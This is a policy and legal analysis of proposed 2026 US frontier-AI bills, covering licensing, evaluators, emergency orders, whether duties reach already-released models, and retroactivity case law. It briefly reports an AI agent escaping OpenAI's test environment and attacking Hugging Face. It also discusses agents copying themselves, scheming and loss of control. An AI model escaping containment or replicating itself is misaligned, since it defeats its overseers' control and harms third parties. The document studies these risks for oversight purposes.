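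According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revision keeps the IVOs, still sets no binding federal safety standards, and is the least prescriptive of the three leading proposals. It would leave stronger state laws in force, which removes the uniformity that the original's supporters valued. Rep. Scott Peters praised uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

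### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three leading proposals that Transformer describes as a full licensing regime, in which a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it.

IVOs would still carry out the evaluations. Federal drug approval divides the work similarly, with the company paying for the trials and the agency judging the results. Because the government's approval would depend on the IVO's evidence, a weak IVO would do more damage under the MONITOR Act than under the FRONTIER Act. A poor assessment under either act would give the public false reassurance about a company's safety practices, but under the MONITOR Act it could also lead the government to approve a dangerous model.

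Before he introduced the bill, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that one of the most promising suggestions was to place independent monitors within AI companies, and that only legislation could make every company accept them. Those monitors would report on risks. The bill goes further by making release depend on a federal decision.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

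Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. The act is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. A discussion draft has no formal standing in Congress. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

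Government evaluators placed inside the companies would test models before release and before internal use, as Hashim and colleagues explain, and the models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. This would address the problem of internal use most directly, because officials would see a model before the company's staff began to rely on it. Developers would also no longer choose their assessors. However, the government would need many skilled evaluators, and in November its testing centre had no permanent leader. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views.

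The sponsors and Transformer's writers describe the blocking power differently. Jacobs spoke of "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues write that the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, which is a much lower threshold. Both descriptions may be right if the draft combines a narrow emergency power with a broader one tied to the safety standards. The difference is large for developers because many models might be judged unacceptable without posing an immediate danger.

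This proposal would regulate a company's research more extensively than any other. CAISI could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on the inputs used to build models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which, according to Transformer, could in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and progress outruns human control.

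A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be harder to check, because it would require an agreed way to measure them, and benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Either limit would apply to a company's whole research programme, so a developer could break it without releasing an unsafe model.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability applies after harm occurs, but it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss.

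### Other proposals in the Senate

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which companies building models such as GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, companies would have had to run risk-management and pre-deployment testing programmes. The senators' 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would start by collecting evidence and leave the decision on licensing until later.

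Developers would have to submit advanced systems before deployment for tests of whether people could turn them into weapons and whether humans could lose control of them, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Energy Department would run the programme. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says the tests would be standardised and sometimes classified, and would include red-team attacks. The department would then use the results to propose permanent rules. Under the U.S. Senate bill, it should look for behaviour including self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI research.

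MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomed this plan in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It notes that the recommendations would be due within 360 days and could include licensing or a new agency. Testing before choosing a standard makes sense when nobody is sure what the standard should be, but in the meantime an alarming test result would not stop a release.

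Senators have also been negotiating a broader bill. The draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September summary of a Reuters report. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so the bill could require the cheap extra safeguard that the FRONTIER Act's definition does not. In early October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described as comprehensive. Both the draft bill and Cantwell's framework were at an earlier stage than the MONITOR Act.

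Some bills propose measures other than testing. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own (Congressman George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

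### Should a model need approval before release?

The dispute over licensing is mainly about what should happen when the evidence is unclear. For example, testers might be unable to tell whether a new model would help a novice produce a dangerous virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model if its own framework allowed, because officials would have to show an imminent risk to stop it. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until it had convinced the government to consent.

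Supporters of approval argue that some mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, are irreversible, and that even a few days of access may be enough for an attacker. They also don't trust companies to judge their own products. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked for government safety standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They did not ask for licensing as such, and the SAFE AI Act would meet most of their demands.

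A more recent argument is that the government already approves releases, but without rules. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's launch in June, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that these events formalised government approval of public releases. There is little evidence of a standing system. For this launch, OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no deadline to hold officials to. A licensing statute could provide both, along with a right of appeal, and in that respect might be better for developers than the present arrangement.

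Opponents can reply that a statute would turn an occasional request into a permanent obligation for everyone, and that officials could still apply informal pressure. Licensing would also give officials another chance to favour one company over another, as Chilson feared under the executive order. Written criteria and court review reduce this risk, but they work slowly, and a delay of a few months may use up most of a model's commercial life.

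A lack of capacity is a more serious objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised another proposed federal framework for relying on things that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors, and warned that these would take years to build. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for such a delay, since the duty to hire an IVO begins only after the regulator has licensed one that can take on the work. A licensing law is harder to run without assessors because, if approval depended on their reports, officials would have to hold up every new model or approve some without proper evidence. Congress could start with a testing programme like Hawley and Blumenthal's and add approval once the methods were ready, but there would be no veto during the years when capabilities might grow fastest.

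Licensing also centers on a model's release, so it may miss internal use and later updates. The SAFE AI Act addresses internal use by requiring testing before it begins. A licensing law could cover updates by requiring new approval for each substantial modification, though the number of applications would rise quickly if the regulator defined "substantial modification" broadly.

Obernolte and his cosponsors present the FRONTIER Act as a way to manage risk without holding back American companies, but an approval queue would slow the American companies that lead the field. Congress could also require approval for foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not easily stop people from downloading a foreign model whose weights were already public.

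The uncertainty argument is the best one for requiring approval. It is strongest for models that may have reached a new level of danger, and much weaker for small updates to models that millions of people have used without disaster. If a regulator with few evaluators could distinguish the two, it would do better to require approval only for the first kind than to put every release through the same process.

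### What the developers want

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained a copy in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger.

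Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but covers more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. It would also require assessors to get a licence, while Anthropic's draft would have them register.

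Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department's export letter in June lends this some support, because it did not rest on any finding that 50 people were at risk. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by October 20 the company had agreed to revise the bill after criticism from safety advocates.

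OpenAI called in September for compulsory tests at set points in a model's development. Hashim and colleagues noted that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also called in early December for standards to keep people in control of the future. A company can support compulsory tests and still object to a government veto, and Altman's reaction to the limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggests how unwelcome a delay can be.

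## Would the bills reach models that are already released?

Some of a bill's duties can apply to released models while others don't, because each duty has its own trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, a large company would not owe a release report on a model it had launched before the law passed. But it would have to cover that model in its safety framework, keep a federal registration current while running it, and switch it off if the Commerce Secretary suspended it as an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has no general exemption for existing models, but it also doesn't require developers to go back and test them all.

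### Five kinds of trigger

Each duty in the bills begins when someone develops a model, releases a new one, substantially modifies one, continues to operate or use one, or discovers that a model is dangerous.

| Trigger | Examples | Effect on a model already released |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing development | SAFE AI Act limits on growth in capabilities | None on the finished model; the limits bind work on its successor |
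| Releasing a new model | FRONTIER Act release report; MONITOR Act approval | Usually none |
| Substantially modifying a model | FRONTIER Act release report | None until the developer makes the change |
| Continuing to operate or use a model | FRONTIER Act framework, registration, audits and IVO assessments | Applies for as long as the model stays in service |
| A finding of danger, or an incident | FRONTIER Act emergency orders and incident reports; shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act | Applies at any time |

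A model's launch date determines whether a duty applies to it only if the duty is triggered by release. A duty triggered by operation would also apply to models released earlier, if the company is still running them when the duty takes effect.

The word "deploy" can blur this distinction. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company deploys a model by making it available to others. It does this on launch day and, in an ordinary sense, on every later day that customers can use the model. If a court read "deploy" in this continuing sense, a duty that seemed to apply only at release would cover every model on sale. Drafters can prevent this by adding an adjective such as "new", as the FRONTIER Act does in its reporting clause.

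The ban on superintelligence in Sen. Sanders's bill, which Barrett reported, is the clearest case of a rule about unreleased systems. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and nobody has released one yet.

### What the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill binds frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 operations. Past training counts, so a company that trained its only frontier model in 2025 would qualify on the day the bill became law, even if it never trained another.

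The release report is the duty most focused on future models. A developer must publish it before or while deploying a frontier model that "is new or includes a substantial modification". A model that customers were already using on the day of enactment fits neither description. However, the bill doesn't define "new", and staged launches make the word hard to apply. If a company gave a model to 50 partners before enactment and opened it to the public afterwards, the model is arguably not new, because the partner launch was already a deployment. But the public launch is a significant change in how the company deploys the model, and would be a substantial modification if it required an assessment of catastrophic risk. The better reading is that the company must publish a report.

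The framework duty has no such adjective. A large developer's framework must apply to "each frontier model of such developer", and the developer must carry out the assessments described in the framework. An older model therefore needs some kind of assessment, but the bill sets no date for fresh test results, and a developer could apparently write a framework that relies on tests from before the launch. The annual audit follows the framework, so it covers older models to the same extent.

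The registration requirement is the one that most clearly covers models already released, and it is also the least demanding. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee, so a developer that only keeps an old model running must still register. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and includes nothing about safety. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

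The IVO assesses very large developers continuously, including their internal use of models. Its standard covers models "made available or used" in commerce, whatever their age. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" invalidate an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. This requirement suits older models particularly well, because a single test before release could not detect dangers that arise later without any change to a model's weights, for example when outside researchers find a better way to connect it to hacking tools.

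Large developers must also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Because the 72 hours start when the company learns those facts, a theft that took place before enactment but was discovered afterwards might well require a report. Whether that would make the duty retroactive depends on the general law on retroactivity.

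### When the duties start

The bill has no general effective date. Under the usual US rule, a statute without one takes effect the day it becomes law, so the clauses on release reports and emergency orders would apply immediately. But large developers would have to publish a framework, retain an auditor and register within a year, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government first licenses one with capacity for the work, with the same 90-day alternative for developers that newly qualify.

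Some of these duties start before the documents they depend on are due. Developers must report substantial modifications from the first day, but the regulator has 180 days to write the criteria for what counts as one. Until then, a company would have only the statutory definition and its few examples. A release report must also describe the assessments a company carried out under its framework, but the framework may not be due for another year.

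The clause headed "Prospective application" covers only regulations that raise the thresholds for training compute, revenue and spending, so it does not exempt existing models from duties that arise later. Such a regulation cannot take effect until 180 days after publication, and it applies only to obligations that arise on or after its effective date. If a company owed a report in March and a higher threshold took its model outside the law in June, the company would still owe the March report.

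The more useful protection for older models is that the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them. A released model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could therefore become a frontier model only through more training or a new statute. This limit would also prevent the regulator from covering smaller models if better algorithms made them dangerous.

### Emergency orders

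The Commerce Secretary's emergency power depends only on the danger a model presents. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that is "present or impending". An order could block only a particular use, class of customers or means of access, or it could let the model keep running with specified safeguards. Commerce could therefore block the dangerous use of a model that many people rely on and leave the rest of the service open, whereas a total shutdown would often be harder to justify.

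The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination, and must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

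If Commerce served a provisional order on April 1, 2027, it could therefore keep a model offline until about mid-August before having to renew. No court could review the provisional order separately, except on a constitutional claim. The order could therefore last more than twice as long as Anthropic's 18-day export restrictions before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it. However, the developer would have had a hearing at which the government must show adequate evidence, and the export letter offered nothing comparable.

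Orders also extend to related models, under two rules. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any model that someone made by changing the suspended model's weights, such as by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). The bill sets no cutoff date for these modified models, so an order would cover a fine-tuned version the developer had released a year earlier.

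The rule is narrower for models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations, which the order automatically covers only if they are developed after it. Suppose a company trained a small model on a large model's answers and released it in January. An order against the large model in March would not automatically apply to the small one, though the Secretary could name it separately. This is one of the few places where the bill protects a model because it already exists. The protection is hard to explain as a safety measure, since a model trained on a dangerous model's answers in January may have learned the same things as one trained in April.

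An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who has actual notice of it and acts in concert with them. People who have downloaded a model's weights and run it independently appear not to be covered. The government could therefore stop a developer from distributing an open model further, but the order alone would not shut down copies already in use.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That restriction might not have prevented the June export letter, which cited foreign military intelligence. A future administration could likewise cite a different danger and still use other laws to limit models already on the market.

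### How many models are over the threshold?

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many released models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from hardware, training time and other evidence, projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed the threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection is already old for this field, but if it is roughly right, the number doubles each year. An exemption for models released before 2027 would then cover few models, though millions of people use some of them.

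### A model released six months before the law

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23, 2026, where House records list it as pending. Suppose the next Congress passes the July text unchanged and the president signs it on March 1, 2027. Suppose also that a company released Model A on September 1, 2026, after training it with 2×10^26 operations, and that the regulator licenses the first IVO with spare capacity on December 1, 2027. The company counts as very large, so every tier of duties applies to it.

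| Date | What begins or falls due | Does it reach Model A? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Reports on new or substantially modified models | No, unless the company modifies it |
| March 1, 2027 | Emergency orders | Yes |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the regulator's rules and incident-reporting channel | Yes, for incidents involving Model A |
| Late November 2027 | First quarterly summary of internal-use risks, if the channel opens on time | Yes, if staff still use it |
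| March 1, 2028 | Framework, first auditor and registration | Yes |
| December 1, 2028 | Deadline for hiring an IVO | Yes, if the model is still available or in use |
| June 1, 2029 | Latest date for the first IVO report, if the company hires at the deadline | Yes, on the same condition |

The law applies to Model A, but its requirements take effect slowly. For the first year, the company can keep selling the model without a published federal framework or an audit. The first IVO report could arrive 33 months after the release. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, so Model A might be several generations old by the time an outside assessor examined it. In effect, the delays partly exempt Model A, although the bill doesn't describe them as an exemption.

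A change to Model A would trigger the reporting duty. Suppose the company first lets customers fine-tune the model on October 1, 2027. The bill gives this as an example of a substantial modification, if it calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The company would then have to publish a report by that day, listing any assessment it had carried out under its framework and the results. Publishing the weights would have the same effect. The company would never owe this report if it left Model A as it was.

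Or suppose that at noon on January 10, 2028 the company learns that someone has copied the model's weights without permission. It must tell the regulator by noon on January 13. That duty applies regardless of when the company released the model, even though the framework isn't due until March.

The bill's text leaves unclear whether the framework must cover a retired model. If the company withdrew Model A in February 2028, it would no longer be operating the model, and its registration would concern only its other work. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "storage", which makes sense because thieves can steal weights from a disk, so the framework might still have to cover Model A. However, the bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce, and a model sitting unused on a company's servers may no longer qualify.

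A developer's size would matter as much as a model's age in determining how heavily the law applied to an existing model. A small company with the same model would need no framework, audit, registration or IVO assessment if it had spent less than $1 billion on AI. Until the company modified Model A, almost nothing would apply to it except incident reporting and emergency orders.

### A model that crosses the threshold later

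Model B starts below the threshold. Its developer trained it with 0.9×10^26 operations and released it on September 1, 2026. It is not a frontier model on the date of enactment, so even an emergency order could not apply to it, however dangerous it proved to be.

In 2028 the developer improves the model with another 0.2×10^26 operations of reinforcement learning. The bill adds this to the original run:

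0.9×10^26 + 0.2×10^26 = 1.1×10^26

The model crosses the threshold halfway through the extra training, on June 15, 2028. A 22 percent increase in compute has changed its legal status. The definition depends on cumulative compute, not on how much the model has improved, so it does not exempt incremental versions. David Sacks gave an assurance that the June executive order, by contrast, would spare them.

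Suppose the company launches the improved version on July 20, 2028 under the same name. It could argue that it owes no release report because Model B is a familiar product and more training isn't a change in "how such model is deployed", which is how the bill defines a substantial modification. There are two good replies. First, the improved version is the company's first frontier model, so it is new as a frontier model. Second, the compute clause refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which treats further training as one kind of substantial modification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan supports the second reply by describing the compute total simply as the original run plus "any subsequent substantial modification". The regulator's rules, due in August 2027, could settle the point before the launch.

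The remaining dates depend on whether the company has had a frontier model before. If it hasn't, but already meets the size tests, it first qualifies as a large frontier developer when Model B crosses the threshold. It then has 90 days from June 15, until September 13, 2028, to publish a framework, retain an auditor and register. It could launch the improved model eight weeks before its framework was due. If the company already had other frontier models, its 90 days would have ended long ago, and its existing framework would have to cover Model B as soon as the model crossed the threshold.

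The older copy of Model B remains below the threshold, because training a copy further does not change the original weights. Its developer could keep offering it alongside the improved version without bringing it under the act. The compute definition does not distinguish training that makes a model more capable from training that makes it safer, so a developer just below 10^26 operations would have a reason to limit both. Safety training usually takes far less compute than an original training run, so this problem affects only models very near the threshold.

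The bill is harder to apply if Model B has open weights and a second company does the extra training on a copy. That company would have spent only 0.2×10^26 operations of its own. But the bill counts the original run as well as later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the second company could count as having trained a frontier model even though another company did the original run. The phrase "the developer" could also mean that the clause counts only a company's work on its own models. The choice between these readings would determine whether many businesses that adapt open models have federal duties.

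### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The MONITOR Act's main requirement is that companies obtain approval before releasing a model, so it would not cover models released before the law took effect. Those models could stay on the market without approval unless another clause forbids companies from continuing to offer unapproved models or sets a deadline to apply.

Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The word "development" suggests a concern with future models, but a press release cannot settle the meaning of a statute. Congress could settle the question with a transitional clause. To exempt older models, the clause could require approval only for models first deployed after a fixed date. To include them, it could forbid companies from making any unapproved model available after that date.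 The choice matters more in a licensing law than in other laws, because an exempt model would not need approval at all.

A licensing law would also need a rule for updates. If it covered only first releases, a developer could put years of improvements into a model from 2026 without seeking approval, but requiring approval for every change would cover trivial fixes too. The law could use the FRONTIER Act's concept of substantial modification to decide which updates need approval, but it would have the same difficulties with Model B.

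Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress enacted the draft on March 1, 2027, the halting power would be available that spring and most of the rest would begin on September 1, 2028. Existing models would therefore face the most drastic measure first, since a model in use can pose the serious and immediate danger Jacobs had in mind as easily as one in development.

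The 18-month wait would also exempt more models if the testing duty covered only those deployed after it took effect. Models released between March 2027 and September 2028 would be exempt, along with those released before enactment. At the growth rate Epoch AI projects, the number of models above 10^26 operations would roughly triple in that time. The wait is meant to give companies and officials time to prepare, but it would exempt most of the frontier models then in existence, including any that developers rushed out to beat the deadline.

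Because the draft has separate tests for internal use and for release, a model could fall outside one and still be subject to the other. If employees began using a model in August 2028 and the company planned to release it in October, the model would fall outside the internal test by a few weeks but still need the external one. A model already on public sale in August would need neither. This reading fits Maloy's explanation of the bill in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's release, which says companies should show that they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use".

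Other parts of the draft could apply to models that are already released. If the duty to meet government safety standards continues after release, a company would have to bring its older models up to standard or withdraw them. If the duty is only a condition of release, it would not apply to older models. The sponsors' outline also includes incident reporting, which ordinarily depends on when an incident happens, as does the proposed liability for a model's unintended actions against other people. A developer could face a claim if its 2026 model harmed someone in 2029, even if the pre-launch testing requirement did not apply to that model.

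### The Energy Department bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, before most of the current frontier models came out. What the bill would do has already changed, because a model that had not been released when the senators wrote it may now have been on sale for a year.

The ambiguity in "deploy" matters most in this bill, which makes deployment conditional on complying with the Energy Department's programme. If deployment is a single act, models launched before enactment would not be covered. If it includes continuing to provide access, a developer would have to comply for its existing models or stop offering them. The daily penalty that ObjectSecurity describes weakly supports the second reading, since a penalty for each day suits a violation that lasts. But the same penalty could apply to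 a company that launched a new model illegally and left it on sale.

The programme's purpose more clearly supports including current models. The U.S. Senate bill requires the plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days of enactment, to draw on "insights, empirical data, and lessons learned from the program". A programme that could examine only models launched after enactment might have very few results by then. Testing models already in use would supply evidence much sooner. This gives the department a reason to seek access to those models, but it would not by itself oblige developers to provide it.

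Some of the programme's work concerns only the future. The department must develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", and these may include nationalization. A released model is relevant to that work mainly as evidence of how quickly the technology is advancing.

### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would apply based on whether a model is still operating and dangerous. It would require a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it, or to limit the model in some other way, in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company without a working switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day,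 and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day.

Both parts of this scheme could apply to models that are already released. A requirement to be able to switch a model off makes little sense unless it covers models already in use. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a power to shut down or restrict risky models and mentions no release date. But the bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decide which companies, models and incidents the rules cover. The agency could include every frontier model in service, or begin with those released after its rules take effect.

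The incident behind the bill shows why a testing requirement tied to release can fail to cover dangerous models. In July 2026 an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Roll Call reports that the agent combined GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. A law that required testing only before public release would have come too late for GPT, which was already released, and would not yet have applied to the other model. A power to act on a loss of control would have covered both models, but only after something had gone wrong.

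Existing closed models could probably meet the requirement without much rebuilding, as Anthropic's shutdown in June suggests. Shutting down an agent that has copied itself to other computers is harder. If the agency applied the rule to open models that are already released, their developers could not fully comply, because they control only the copies on their own servers.

Congress would also have to reconcile the bill with the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text, another law can authorise a restriction on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without adding such a reference, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. A court might well apply whichever law Congress had passed later, but the model would still be running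 while the company made that argument.

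## When does a new law count as retroactive?

American courts treat a law as retroactive when it attaches new legal consequences to events that were over before Congress passed it. A law that regulates what a company does after the law passes is prospective, even if it concerns a product the company launched years earlier. Congress could therefore require tests of models already on the market without legislating retroactively, but a fine for the original launch would be retroactive.

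### The presumption against retroactivity

The leading case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Congress had amended the federal ban on employment discrimination to let victims claim compensatory and punitive damages, and an employer argued that it did not owe them for discrimination before the amendment. The employer won. The discrimination was already illegal when it happened, but the Supreme Court held that adding a new remedy for it would still be retroactive.

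Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012), a court first checks whether Congress expressly stated which events the law covers. If Congress did not, the court considers whether the provision "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If it does, the court presumes that Congress did not intend this and applies the old law to those events. Justice Joseph Story's fuller list of such consequences, from 1814, includes taking away vested rights and imposing a new duty or disability "in respect to transactions or considerations already past".

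The presumption is a rule for reading statutes, so Congress can override it with clear words. One definition in a 1996 immigration act did this by covering convictions entered "before, on, or after" the act's enactment. Courts require this clarity out of fairness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026), they worry about imposing liability when it is too late for people to change their behaviour. A pre-launch testing requirement would raise this concern if it applied to models already launched, because their developers could no longer comply.

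### Laws that upset expectations

Many prospective laws hurt people who planned around the old rules. Justice Antonin Scalia gave an example in his concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). The Treasury begins to tax future income from a type of trust that used to be tax-free, including trusts set up before the change. The old trusts become less attractive, but nobody owes tax on past income. Scalia called this effect "secondary" retroactivity and distinguished it from changing the past legal consequences of past actions. Similarly, a new testing duty would make a developer's expensive existing model less profitable without making its earlier sales unlawful.

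The rule in *Bowen* was retroactive. In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services changed a formula for paying hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A court struck down the change because the department had not taken public comments. In 1984 the department reissued it, backdated it to July 1981, and took back more than $2 million from seven hospitals. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the department, holding that an agency generally cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly gives it that power. Scalia added that the department could have applied the same formula to the hospitals' future costs, even if they had signed long-term contracts in reliance on the old one.

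This limit matters for AI because agencies would write many of the details of a federal testing law. If the regulator defined "substantial modification" in August, that definition could not by itself make a developer liable for a May update that the statute did not cover. But Scalia noted that the limit applies only to rules. When an agency decides an individual case, it may interpret the statute and apply that interpretation to past conduct, provided it has no earlier interpretive rule on the point. The developer could therefore still face a claim that the statute itself covered the May update.

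### Past acts and present conduct

Panagis Vartelas, a lawful permanent resident born in Greece, pleaded guilty in 1994 to conspiring to make counterfeit securities. Under the immigration act of 1996, residents with convictions like his risked permanent removal when they returned from even a short trip abroad. Officials applied the act to him in 2003 after he spent a week visiting his parents. The government argued that the act regulated his return, which took place long after 1996. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that his travel was innocent and that officials treated it differently from anyone else's only because of the old conviction.

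The majority accepted that a law can take account of the past and still be prospective. In an earlier case, the Court had applied the 1996 act to a man who re-entered the country illegally before it passed, because he chose to stay afterwards. The act applied to that choice, not to "a past act that he is helpless to undo". The majority reasoned that bans on gun possession by convicted felons are also prospective because they address a present danger.

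Scalia, dissenting with two other justices, preferred a simpler test. He would identify the activity a statute regulates and check whether the person did it before or after the statute took effect. Vartelas travelled after that date, so Scalia thought the law was clearly not retroactive as applied to him. He complained that the majority's test depended on why Congress passed a law, and that lower courts would struggle to apply it consistently.

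For AI, the disagreement would matter most where a duty depends on a company's history, as in the FRONTIER Act, which covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model. Under Scalia's test, a company that failed to register after the deadline would be breaking a prospective law, however it had qualified as a frontier developer. Under the majority's test, the government would do better to tie the duty to something current, such as a model the company still runs, which would be easy to do for an active developer. A company that trained one frontier model in 2025, deleted it and left the field would have a stronger argument that the government was burdening it for a completed act.

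Neither company would have to prove that it had relied on the absence of a testing law. The majority held that the presumption does not require proof of reliance, although likely reliance strengthens the case for reading a law as prospective.

### When Congress deliberately reaches back

If Congress clearly makes a law retroactive, a challenger has to rely on the Constitution. Its Ex Post Facto Clause bars Congress from making an act criminal after someone has committed it, or increasing the punishment afterwards. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts apply the clause only to penal laws, and decide whether a law is penal by its substance rather than its label. Retroactive civil laws face a looser test under the Due Process Clause. They must pursue a legitimate purpose by rational means, and they fail if they are arbitrary or "particularly harsh and oppressive".

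The U.S. Supreme Court applied the looser test to coal companies in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976). Congress had required mine operators to compensate miners disabled by black lung disease, including miners who left the industry before the law passed. The operators objected that they were paying for past acts that were lawful at the time, some of which were not known to be dangerous. The Court upheld the law, holding that legislation is not unlawful solely because it upsets settled expectations. But it required a separate justification for the retrospective part, and accepted that the law spread the costs to those who had profited from the miners' work. The Court said it would "hesitate to approve" the same liability if the aim were to deter or to assign blame, because the operators might not have known of the danger or might have relied on the law as it stood.

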